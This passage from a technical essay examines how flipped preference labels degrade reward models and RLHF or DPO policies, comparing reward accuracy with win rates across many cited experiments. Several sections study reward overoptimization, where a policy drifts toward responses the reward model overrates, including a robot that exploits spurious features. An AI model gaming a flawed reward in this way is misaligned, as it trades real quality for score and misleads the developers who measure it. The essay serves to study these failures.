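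The losses are small, as this view predicts, but they do not steepen much as more labels are flipped. On HH, the first 20 points of flips lowered the win rate by 2.7 points and the next 20 lowered it by 2.2, even though the second step should have destroyed far more of the useful data. This may be because DPO contributed little to the win rate. The policy started from a capable instruction-tuned model, which may have beaten many of the HH reference responses without any preference training. The reported results omit the SFT model's win rate. If it was 78% on HH, for example, a 40% flip rate removed three-quarters of the benefit of DPO.

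### Where averaging fails

Averaging out random errors requires many labels on the same question. A typical preference dataset has only one label for each pair, so the model has to pool evidence from similar pairs on other prompts. A common type of request may have thousands of similar pairs, but a rare one may have only a few, in which case a single flipped label could determine what the model learns.

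Noise can also leave a small dataset with too little information overall. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, all with a clear difference in quality, and reversed 40% of the labels. The average score from a gold sentiment model fell from 0.99 to 0.88 with DPO and to 0.78 with PPO. These losses are substantial for an easy task, but by the arithmetic above, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are equivalent to only about 400 clean ones.

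A more serious objection is that a model can memorize wrong labels when it makes repeated passes over the same data. Once the model favours the better response, each wrong label pulls harder on the margin than a correct one does. If the model cannot tell the mislabelled pairs from the others, these opposing pulls balance and the margin settles at its reduced value. But a large network can tell individual pairs apart, so with enough passes it can fit each wrong label separately instead of averaging over the errors.

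*On Symmetric Losses* includes an experiment in which this probably happened. A small image network learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was the better response, and made 100 passes over the data. Without flips, it ranked 89.8% of test pairs correctly. The last column below shows the accuracy expected if the network simply copied the noisy label of one similar training pair each time:

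| Flip rate | Measured accuracy | Expected from copying labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 58.0% |

The close match suggests that the network did almost no averaging. The labels still contained the information, since the same network reached 89.9% at a 10% flip rate when trained with a loss function that limits the influence of any one pair. In the language experiments that showed small losses, DPO made only one pass over the data, so they are weak evidence that noise will do little harm when a developer makes several passes.

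The last objection is that real errors are not random. Some non-random errors do a policy little harm, such as confusing two responses of nearly equal quality. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which produces most of its errors on close pairs. About 34% of the labels then differed from the gold model's ranking, but the peak gold score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

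Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose the longer response is worse in 15% of pairs, and annotators mislabel two-thirds of those pairs because they favour length. Only 10% of all labels are wrong, but the flip rate η among those pairs is 67%, so the multiplier 1 − 2η is negative and the labels favour the worse response. More labels from the same annotators would make the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

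*On Symmetric Losses* proves that one-sided errors are equivalent to random flips at their average rate, and gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. The equivalence holds for an annotator who tends to click the left response, if the positions are shuffled, but it fails for the one who favours GPT-4, because those errors all reward the same style of writing, which a model can learn. Experiments that flip labels uniformly at random cannot measure this damage, since uniform flips favour no style.

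## The view that reward accuracy hides most of the damage

Reward accuracy may fall only slightly because it is a poor measure of the damage wrong labels do to a reward model. On this view, accuracy and win rate measure the same damage on different scales, and the damage seen in the win rate was already present in the reward model rather than growing between the reward model and the policy.

The view is about the gap between the loss in win rate and the loss in reward accuracy, so it doesn't apply to the 30-point drop that Gao and colleagues reported.

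### Swapped labels in HH

The most direct evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which began with choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone replaces the option they chose. Fifty online participants picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choices in writing. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, and participants did not object in 91% of those trials. The switch came after they had chosen, so this figure does not estimate how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. But it raised the question of how many wrong labels a reward model could be trained on before a developer noticed.

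Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the HH training set, which has 160,800 pairs, and trained two kinds of reward model on each version for one pass over the data. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Wu ran every setting with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested all the models on the same 8,552 held-out pairs with their original labels.

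The small model's accuracy fell to chance when half the labels were swapped, a loss of 17.4 points, so it must have started at about 67%. That makes it possible to express each loss as a share of the model's initial lead over guessing:

| Labels swapped | Fall in reward accuracy | Share of the lead over guessing lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
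| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | not stated |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | 44% |

The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the small model's margins and found that they halved at a swap rate of 16.3%, where accuracy had dropped by only about 2 points. The large model's margins halved at 32.6%, but that figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve because Wu tested no swap rates between 30% and 50%. If a reward model learned the label frequencies exactly, all its margins would halve by a swap rate of 25% at the latest. The large model's margins halved later than that, so it probably had not reached its full margins even on unswapped labels.

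A smaller margin can be harmless. If every margin shrinks by the same factor, best-of-n still picks the same responses, and a developer using RLHF can compensate by lowering β. Accuracy can understate the damage, but the average margin can therefore overstate it.

The changed rankings are better evidence that accuracy misses some of the effects of label noise. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean-trained model, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. It must have got about 6% of the pairs newly wrong and about 5% newly right, and accuracy shows only the difference. However, some of these changes would occur between any two training runs, and Wu does not state how often two clean-trained models disagree.

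Wu also found that rewards depended more on response length as noise increased. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.22 at 10% and 0.29 at 30%. Annotators often prefer longer responses, so a reward model that relies on length will still rank many test pairs as the annotators did. Its accuracy can stay high even as its scores depend less on content. Wu thinks this partly explains why accuracy fell so little.

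### Choosing from 64 responses

Wu then tested whether the damage reached the responses a user would see. A separate language model wrote 64 candidate responses to each of 200 HH prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the clean-trained reward model's score for that response served as the gold score. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 when the clean-trained model also made the selections, but by effectively zero when a reward model trained on 50% swapped labels made them.

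At a 50% swap rate, accuracy had fallen to chance, so it did not hide the damage and the result does little to support the view. The informative cases are swap rates of 10% and 20%, where accuracy barely moved. Wu plots curves for these rates but gives no values, and reports only that the gain shrinks progressively as swaps increase. The test also measured gold scores, not win rates, so it doesn't show how many win-rate points correspond to the 0.9-point change in accuracy.

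The choice of judge makes the clean-trained reward model look better than it is, because that model was graded by itself or by a near copy trained on the same labels. Its gain therefore includes credit for any quirks it picked up from HH. A reward model trained on swapped labels could lose gold score just by having different quirks. Human judges might see a smaller difference.

Wu stresses that every reward model gave higher scores as the number of candidates grew, including the one trained on coin flips. This happens with any scorer, because the highest of 64 numbers is almost always higher than the first. A developer should not be reassured by such a rise or take it as a sign of noisy labels.

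### Swapping the clearest or the least clear pairs

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The small reward model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, almost as many as after swapping half the labels at random. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, with 23% of test pairs ranked differently.

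A mislabelled clear pair should have more influence on training than a mislabelled close one. If 55% of annotators prefer response A, swapping a label that favours A reduces the share of annotators who agree with it from 55% to 45%. If 95% prefer A, the share falls from 95% to 5%. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, and a correctly labelled clear pair does have little effect on training. At a margin of 3, though, swapping the label raises the size of the gradient from 0.05 to 0.95.

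The paper does not explain which model supplied the margins, or whether a pair counted as small-margin when that model's ranking contradicted the label. Either detail could change what the test measured. The test is weak evidence about which errors matter most until someone repeats it.

### How wrong test labels shrink the measured loss

Even a reward model that has deteriorated badly can show a small fall in accuracy if the test labels contain errors. A test pair counts as correct in two situations: the reward model ranks the responses correctly and the label is right, or the reward model ranks them wrongly and the label is wrong too. Let a be the model's true accuracy and δ the share of test labels that are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors,

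measured accuracy = (1 − δ)a + δ(1 − a) = δ + (1 − 2δ)a

When 25% of test labels are flipped at random (δ = 0.25), a perfect reward model scores 75%. A drop in true accuracy from 90% to 80% then appears as a drop from 70% to 65%, half its actual size.

A quarter is a plausible error rate for HH, though the evidence is rough. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between the dataset's annotators and researchers, and infers that 10–15% of the labels are wrong. That seems too low, because if two equally reliable people err independently and agree 63% of the time, each is wrong about 25% of the time. Wu's own participants agreed with the HH labels on only 56% of pairs. But some of this disagreement must reflect taste, and counting it as error would make δ too large.

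*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the HH test set that flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious and confirmed errors in 191, about 2% of the test set. Because the audit examined only flagged pairs, the true share could be much higher. Removing the 191 errors raised the measured accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on the uncleaned data, from 68.5% to 69.2%.

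The audit can also be used to test the formula's independence assumption, which is that the model ranks mislabelled pairs as accurately as other pairs. In 142 of the confirmed errors, the correct label was the reverse of the original. The DPO model agreed with the corrected label on 69% of these pairs, almost the same as its accuracy on the rest of the test set, which is consistent with the assumption. With only 142 pairs, however, the 69% could easily be off by 8 points.

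Independence probably fails to some extent in most datasets. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds this into its simulated annotators. Reward models struggle with the same pairs. If a test label is no better than a coin flip, the reward model has an even chance of matching it however it ranks the responses, so the accuracy figure doesn't show damage confined to such pairs. Shared biases are also a problem, because if annotators favour long responses in both the training and the test data, a reward model scores higher for copying their mistakes.

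Under the formula, wrong test labels multiply a model's lead over guessing by 1 − 2δ at every training flip rate. They change the number of points lost but not the share of the lead lost, so the share is more useful for comparing experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset with graded preferences. When half of its training labels were arbitrary, roughly like flipping a quarter of them, its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell 8.6 points, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Wu's small model lost fewer points on HH, 2.5 at a 20% swap rate and 4.5 at 30%. But the larger model lost 25% of its lead over guessing, which is within the range of 14% to 26% that Wu's model lost at those two rates. The two experiments differ in model, dataset and training loss, so the match could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected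 if errors in the HH test labels made the measured loss smaller.

Other RewardBench results fit this view less well. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench, like accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets, held up until the flip rate reached 30–40%. RewardBench pairs are chosen to have a clear winner, so if wrong test labels were hiding most of the damage, the damage should have been more visible on RewardBench than on the held-out pairs.

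### From accuracy to win rate

Accuracy and win rate would fall at different rates even if every test label were right. The following calculation is only an illustration of the rough sizes involved.

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the reward does too, and the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Given two random responses, the reward model ranks them correctly with probability

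½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Now let the reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, and compare its pick with another random response from the same model. The highest of 16 normally distributed rewards is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The true quality of the chosen response is only ρ times as far above average, which is 1.59 standard deviations at ρ = 0.9 and 0.53 at ρ = 0.3. If M is the highest of the 16 rewards in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the win rate is the average of

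Φ(ρM/√(2 − ρ²))

over the possible values of M. The results are:

| Correlation ρ | True accuracy | Measured accuracy, 25% of test labels wrong | Best-of-16 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 67.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 64.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| 0.3 | 59.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |

When the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8, true accuracy falls 6 points and the win rate falls 4. A good reward model can make some errors and still pick a winning response, because several of the 16 responses are usually good enough to beat a random opponent. When the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, true accuracy falls 11 points and the win rate falls 14.

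Errors in the test labels halve the measured fall in accuracy but don't affect the win rate. As the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the win rate falls 1.2 times as far as measured accuracy. The ratio rises to 1.8 between 0.8 and 0.6, and to 2.6 between 0.6 and 0.3. If accuracy drops by 5 points and the win rate by 14, the whole gap can come from how the two measures work, although an experimenter might suspect that reinforcement learning had made the errors worse.

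For the reward model that Wu trained, the calculation predicts a much smaller gap between the loss of accuracy and the loss of win rate. The model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. Converting those accuracies into best-of-16 win rates gives losses of about 1, 3 and 6 points.

These predictions are nearly the same whether none or a quarter of the HH test labels are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, the true loss of accuracy is twice the measured loss, but the reward model's true accuracy also starts at about 85%, where the win rate is less sensitive to errors, instead of 67%, so the two effects almost cancel. The predicted win rate falls two or three times as much as measured accuracy only when the reward model is already poor or the noise makes it so. For example, if a quarter of the test labels are wrong, swapping half the training labels lowers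 measured accuracy by 17 points and the predicted win rate by 40, from about 90% to 50%.

Accuracy's insensitivity can therefore explain a modest gap at low flip rates and a large one near 50%. This calculation would not explain an experiment in which flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 1 point and win rate by 10 points.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

The normal model assumes that two reward models with the same accuracy produce equally good policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with label flips in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the copy and measured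 how much its score from the gold model improved, relative to a policy optimized directly against the gold model.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But some reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. Accuracy was measured against the same gold model that judged the policies, so wrong test labels cannot explain these differences, and accuracy itself leaves out something that affects policy quality.

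Reward accuracy averages over all kinds of response pairs, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted the policy's performance under PPO when the test pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks the best responses.

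Reward margins are not an easy replacement for accuracy. Wen and colleagues also tried calibration error, which measures how closely the confidence implied by a model's margins matches how often it is right. Its rank correlation with policy quality was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Calibration error is not the same as the average margin that Wu tracked, but the result is a reason to doubt that a halved margin signals a much worse policy. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two helped only slightly.

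Accuracy is a weaker predictor of policy improvement when reward models differ in more than their flip rates. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also cites earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models did not always produce stronger policies.

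Shang and colleagues argue that some reward model errors barely affect training. If the model scores a response below the policy's current average, reinforcement learning will generally make that response less likely. It hardly matters if the score should have been lower still, or if the response should have ranked just below another poor one. When they excluded these errors, accuracy usually predicted the policy's performance better.

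They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to generate, but this did not consistently help. So the rarity of some test responses, which is Zhang and Ranganath's objection to accuracy, does not seem to be the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these experiments.

Accuracy can also overstate damage if some errors are harmless. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces an updated benchmark for reward models, describes PPO runs in which reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. But policies became much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the two had trained on different kinds of prompts, and a developer could not have detected either problem from the benchmark score.

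Accuracy is an unreliable measure that can overstate damage as well as hide it. The view is right only if label flips do harm that accuracy misses, but in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which varied only the flips, accuracy was a fairly good guide.

### Policies that get worse during training

If accuracy is insensitive to damage in the reward model, that can explain why a policy turns out worse than expected from its reward model's accuracy, but not why the policy improves for a while and then declines. The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so any damage that accuracy failed to show was present from the first step.

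In the normal model, choosing from more responses always raises the win rate as long as the correlation ρ between reward and quality is positive. A weak reward model only slows the improvement. At ρ = 0.3, the win rate is 65% with 16 responses and about 69% with 64.

Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in their best-of-n tests. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, gold scores hardly fell as n increased, in line with the normal model. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold scores eventually declined for nearly every other reward model. Some of the reward models in the two tests agreed with their gold standards about equally often, so accuracy did not predict which ones would cause a decline.

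A starker case appears in Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, who compared two language models that act as judges by writing out their reasoning before choosing a response. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were within a point of each other on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

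Lai and colleagues trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The experiment did not vary label noise, so it cannot show that flipped labels cause such a collapse. It does support the claim that benchmark accuracy can miss a serious difference between reward models. But RRM-32B's accuracy was the same at the start and end of training, and only the policy had changed.

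## The view that optimization compounds errors in the reward

Errors in a fixed reward model can do more damage as the policy changes, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. On this view, flipped labels leave some errors in the reward, perhaps too few to lower accuracy much, and optimization shifts the policy toward the responses those errors favor. The drop in win rate then depends on both how many labels are wrong and how hard the developer optimizes.

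### How a policy ends up on overrated responses

Suppose a response's learned score is its true quality plus an error that averages zero, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across the SFT model's responses. The highest-scoring responses then have a positive average error, because most of them are both good and overrated. On average, half of their lead over the mean score is error. Any method that favours high scores therefore favours overrated responses.

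The factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy then magnifies the difference, especially when β is low. As the policy shifts, it also produces more responses of the overrated kind. If the preference data contained few of these, their scores rest on little evidence, and later updates increasingly depend on those scores.

A small example shows how much β matters. For some prompt, the SFT model gives a good response A 30% of the time, an ordinary response B 69% of the time and a bad response C 1% of the time. Their true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2.5.

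| | SFT model | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 30.0% | 52.6% | 16.8% |
| Probability of B | 69.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| Probability of C | 1.0% | 2.9% | 83.2% |
| Average learned score | 1.32 | 1.57 | 2.42 |
| Average true quality | 1.29 | 1.50 | 0.34 |
| Average true quality if C had the right score | 1.29 | 1.54 | 2.00 |

The mistake lowers true quality by 0.04 at β = 1 and by 1.66 at β = 0.1, about forty times as much. The reward model is the same in both cases and correctly ranks 95% of pairs of different responses from the SFT model. The learned score is higher at β = 0.1 than at β = 1 while true quality is lower, which researchers call overoptimization.

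Stronger optimization magnifies an error in the reward only when the error makes a bad response outscore the good ones. If the reward model had given C a score of 1.5, still far too high but below A's, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would have cut C's probability from 1.1% to 0.02%.

### PPO with 30% of the labels flipped

The experiment that best fits this view is in an appendix to *Two Minds Better Than One*, a paper about filtering noisy labels by Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025). They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on unflipped labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then used each to train a policy with PPO, with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold standard.

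The policy's gold score improved consistently with the clean reward model. With the noisy one, the score declined late in training, and the policy moved further from the reference model in KL divergence. On Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the win rate was 74.3% for the clean-trained policy and 48.7% for the noise-trained policy.

Zhang and colleagues do not say what the policies were compared with here. The two win rates add up to more than 100%, so the policies cannot have been compared with each other. For the paper's main results, GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. If it did the same here, the noise-trained policy did about as well as those targets.

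The loss is 25.6 points of win rate for 30 points of flips, or less than one point per point of flip rate. By that measure there is no amplification. To compare the loss with reward accuracy, one has to turn to other runs in the same paper, at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%:

| Flip rate | Reward accuracy, HH | Reward accuracy, UltraFeedback | DPO win rate, Anthropic-Helpful | DPO win rate, Anthropic-Harmless | DPO win rate, TL;DR |
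|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 83.5% | 69.5% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 62.6% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 46.5% |

The DPO win rates count each tie as half a win. The paper gives no accuracy for the two reward models used in the PPO runs. If accuracy on HH with 30% of labels flipped was between the figures for 20% and 40%, it fell by 2 to 8 points, and the PPO policy's win rate fell by 3 to 16 times as many. Accuracy's insensitivity to noise does not seem to explain all of this difference, because under the normal model from the previous section, even the full drop in accuracy from 68.1% to 60.0% would lower the best-of-16 win rate by only 11 to 13 points.

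The DPO results on Anthropic-Helpful are consistent with this view. DPO lost 2.5 points at a 20% flip rate and 7.5 at 40%, far less than PPO lost at 30%. DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded pairs and never samples new responses in search of higher scores, so it has less opportunity to find overrated ones. But the clean-trained PPO and DPO policies also had different win rates, and they may not have been compared against the same opponent.

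On TL;DR, DPO's win rate fell by 12.5 points when 20% of the labels were flipped and by 22 points when 40% were. Flipped labels can evidently lower a policy's win rate a lot even without PPO or a separate reward model. The Anthropic-Harmless results suggest that these estimates are imprecise, since the win rate was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. GPT-4 judged 300 prompts per comparison, so chance could produce a difference of that size, and it could easily account for the 2.5-point loss on Anthropic-Helpful.

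Label noise can reduce reward accuracy more than it did on HH. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Skywork-Reward, a dataset its makers had filtered for quality, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% at a 20% flip rate and to 60.6% at 40%. Existing label errors may explain part of the difference, since random flips add fewer wrong labels to a dataset that already contains many.

For reward models trained on HH, RewardBench accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 64.4% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. This comparison is less reliable because the paper reports the same five RewardBench figures for the model trained on unflipped HH labels and for a model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

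Zhang and colleagues also used PPO to test the effect of the label errors already in HH. They trained a reward model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average training loss, and the resulting policy won 40.7% and lost 21.6% of its comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful. The policy based on the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. This suggests that some of the discarded labels were harmful, though a low loss also marks pairs that are easy to judge.

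They propose training two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks out the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model learns only from those. Both models start with the pairs where the preference is clearest and move toward the closest calls, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same scheme to DPO with 20% of the labels flipped, the two resulting policies had win rates of 64.5% and 67.0% on TL;DR, recovering most of the win rate lost to the noise.

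An ordinary reward model was trained on Skywork-Reward with 40% of the labels flipped. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss after training, 78% had flipped labels. If the model had memorized the flips, it would have fitted those pairs as well as the others. The errors in its scores therefore probably came more from flipped labels weakening the evidence than from the model memorizing them.

### Earlier evidence from text and from robots

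Researchers had seen noise and overoptimization occur together before. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (not the Gao of the 2024 win-rate experiment) introduced a way to study overoptimization by tracking a policy's gold score as optimization proceeds. Their labels came from the gold model and contained no noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment both without noise and with 25% of the labels wrong. Its policy had 1.4 billion parameters and its reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, all small by current standards.

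"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, where the KL divergence from the SFT model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 8.4. Overoptimization was still difficult to observe with clean labels, so the experiments used noisy labels to make it visible.

PPO overoptimized more readily. With 25% noise and a single reward model, it needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining, and that penalty significantly lowered the final gold score. When Coste and colleagues combined five reward models and lowered the reward for responses on which the models disagreed, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

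The five reward models learned from the same data with different random seeds, so their disagreement roughly indicates how unreliable a score is. Noise made the variance between their scores much higher at the start of PPO. When the policy trained on their average score, the variance grew by a factor of about 2.5, which is fairly direct evidence that optimization leads a policy towards responses whose scores are unreliable. However, the variance grew by a similar factor, almost 3, with clean labels, so noise raised the starting variance but did not make optimization multiply it by more.

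If noise leads a policy into many more overrated responses, ensembles, which guard against them, should help much more when labels are noisy. For best-of-n, ensembles improved the gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Their advantage in win rate hardly changed, however. Policies that avoided ensemble disagreement beat single-model PPO policies 60.2% of the time with clean labels and 63.0% with noisy ones, and for best-of-n the clean and noisy win rates differed by only a point. These differences are about as large as the standard deviation between reward models.

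Accuracy and performance diverged more sharply in an older experiment with simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of robot movements, for tasks such as feeding a patient with a spoon, and then trained robots on the learned rewards. They tried four kinds of label noise, including random flips at a 10% rate. Test accuracy stayed high under noise, but the robots performed far worse. Reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

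Noise did the most harm when the reward model's input included distractor features (measurements, such as a robot's joint angle, that don't affect the true reward but may happen to correlate with it). Tien and colleagues used a symmetric form of KL divergence to estimate how far each trained robot's behaviour had moved from the reward model's training data. In the feeding task, noise from a Bradley-Terry annotator raised this estimate from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

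A plausible reading is that noise weakens the evidence that separates real causes of quality from coincidences, and the robot then exploits the coincidences. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned rewards and the true one, where 0 means they are equivalent. The reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced (0.164 against 0.130).

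These robots had no SFT model to constrain their policies, as language models do, and their reward models were tiny networks. The robots often failed even with perfect labels. One feeding robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, because the spoon approached from the front in most of the training examples and the learned reward didn't capture when to stop. The experiment shows that noise can hurt a policy badly while test accuracy stays high, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in language models.

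### Errors that do not compound

Selecting for high reward favours overrated responses, but it also favours good ones, so it need not make a policy worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this selection still improves quality. They wrote the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise, as the normal distribution is.

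Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Extreme errors are so rare that relying on error alone is an inefficient way to get a high reward, so the policy favors better responses that are also somewhat overrated. Under these conditions, noise can slow the improvement, but further optimization never reverses it.

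With heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, a policy can raise its average score without any gain in quality by giving a tiny share of responses with enormous errors, while staying arbitrarily close to the SFT model in KL divergence. But the public reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it for 1% of responses would result in a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

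The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say it probably fails in practice, and they suggest this explains the overoptimization other researchers have seen. They also give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, yet stricter selection can lower average quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Keeping responses that score above 1, about the top 37%, gives an average quality of about 0.74. Keeping only those above 4, the top 2%, lowers it to about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large errors.

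Even when an experimenter flips labels at random, without looking at the responses, the errors in the learned scores can be correlated. A reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones, so a chance excess of flips in favour of long answers can make it overrate all long answers. Wu's reward models depended more on length as the swap rate rose. The scores are also likely to be least reliable for unusual responses, because there are few similar pairs to average over.

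Some errors do no harm, and a few help. Besides errors on low-scoring responses, Shang and colleagues identified errors on responses the policy almost never samples as harmless under policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Such responses have little influence on training, however wrong their scores.

That protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that a set of wrongly scored responses changes the policy by less than a chosen amount if the set's initial probability is below a threshold, but the threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the example with three responses, C could have had almost no effect in a short run and come to dominate the policy in a long one. The result therefore fits the idea that damage grows with optimization, although it only guarantees safety below the threshold and does not predict harm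 above it.

The reward errors that help training involve mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a quality of 1, a decent one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially produces the decent one far more often than the best. Policy gradient then raises the probability of the decent response so quickly that the best one becomes even rarer, and progress can stall for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly scoring the decent response at −1 prevents this stall. In an experiment, a small Qwen model had to satisfy two formatting rules at once. It sometimes learned only the easier rule when it received half credit for meeting one, but learned both when it received no credit for partial success.

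The theory assumes a simplified policy and a single prompt, and it gives no reason to think that random flips produce more helpful errors than harmful ones. But it does imply that counting a reward model's errors isn't enough to predict how much performance the policy will lose.

### Slow learning as a rival explanation

A policy trained on noisy labels may have a low win rate because it has learned less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned scores across the policy's responses. If a reward model gives all likely responses nearly the same score, the training gradient is close to zero, even if every ranking is correct.

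Label flips reduce this variance. A 30% flip rate shrinks the margins of close pairs to 40% of their original size, which cuts the variance to 16% of its original value. The minimum training time then rises by a factor of about 1.8. With a fixed number of training steps, the policy could finish well short of one trained on clean labels.

Experiments in the same paper show that this effect can outweigh accuracy. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters, and all the reward models were rescaled to a common range. One reward model ranked every pair as the gold model did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold score more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only about 60–75% of pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. During the first two passes over the prompts, some of these less accurate models improved the policy faster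 than the gold model did.

Slow learning could explain some losses that look like compounded errors, such as the drop in gold score that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found after PPO with 40% of labels flipped. The final score alone doesn't show whether a policy moved too little from the reference model or too far. However, slow learning does not fit the PPO run by Zhang and colleagues. A policy that learns slowly should stay close to the reference model and still be improving when training stops, but their noise-trained policy moved further away and got worse.

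### Why the noisy reward moved the policy further

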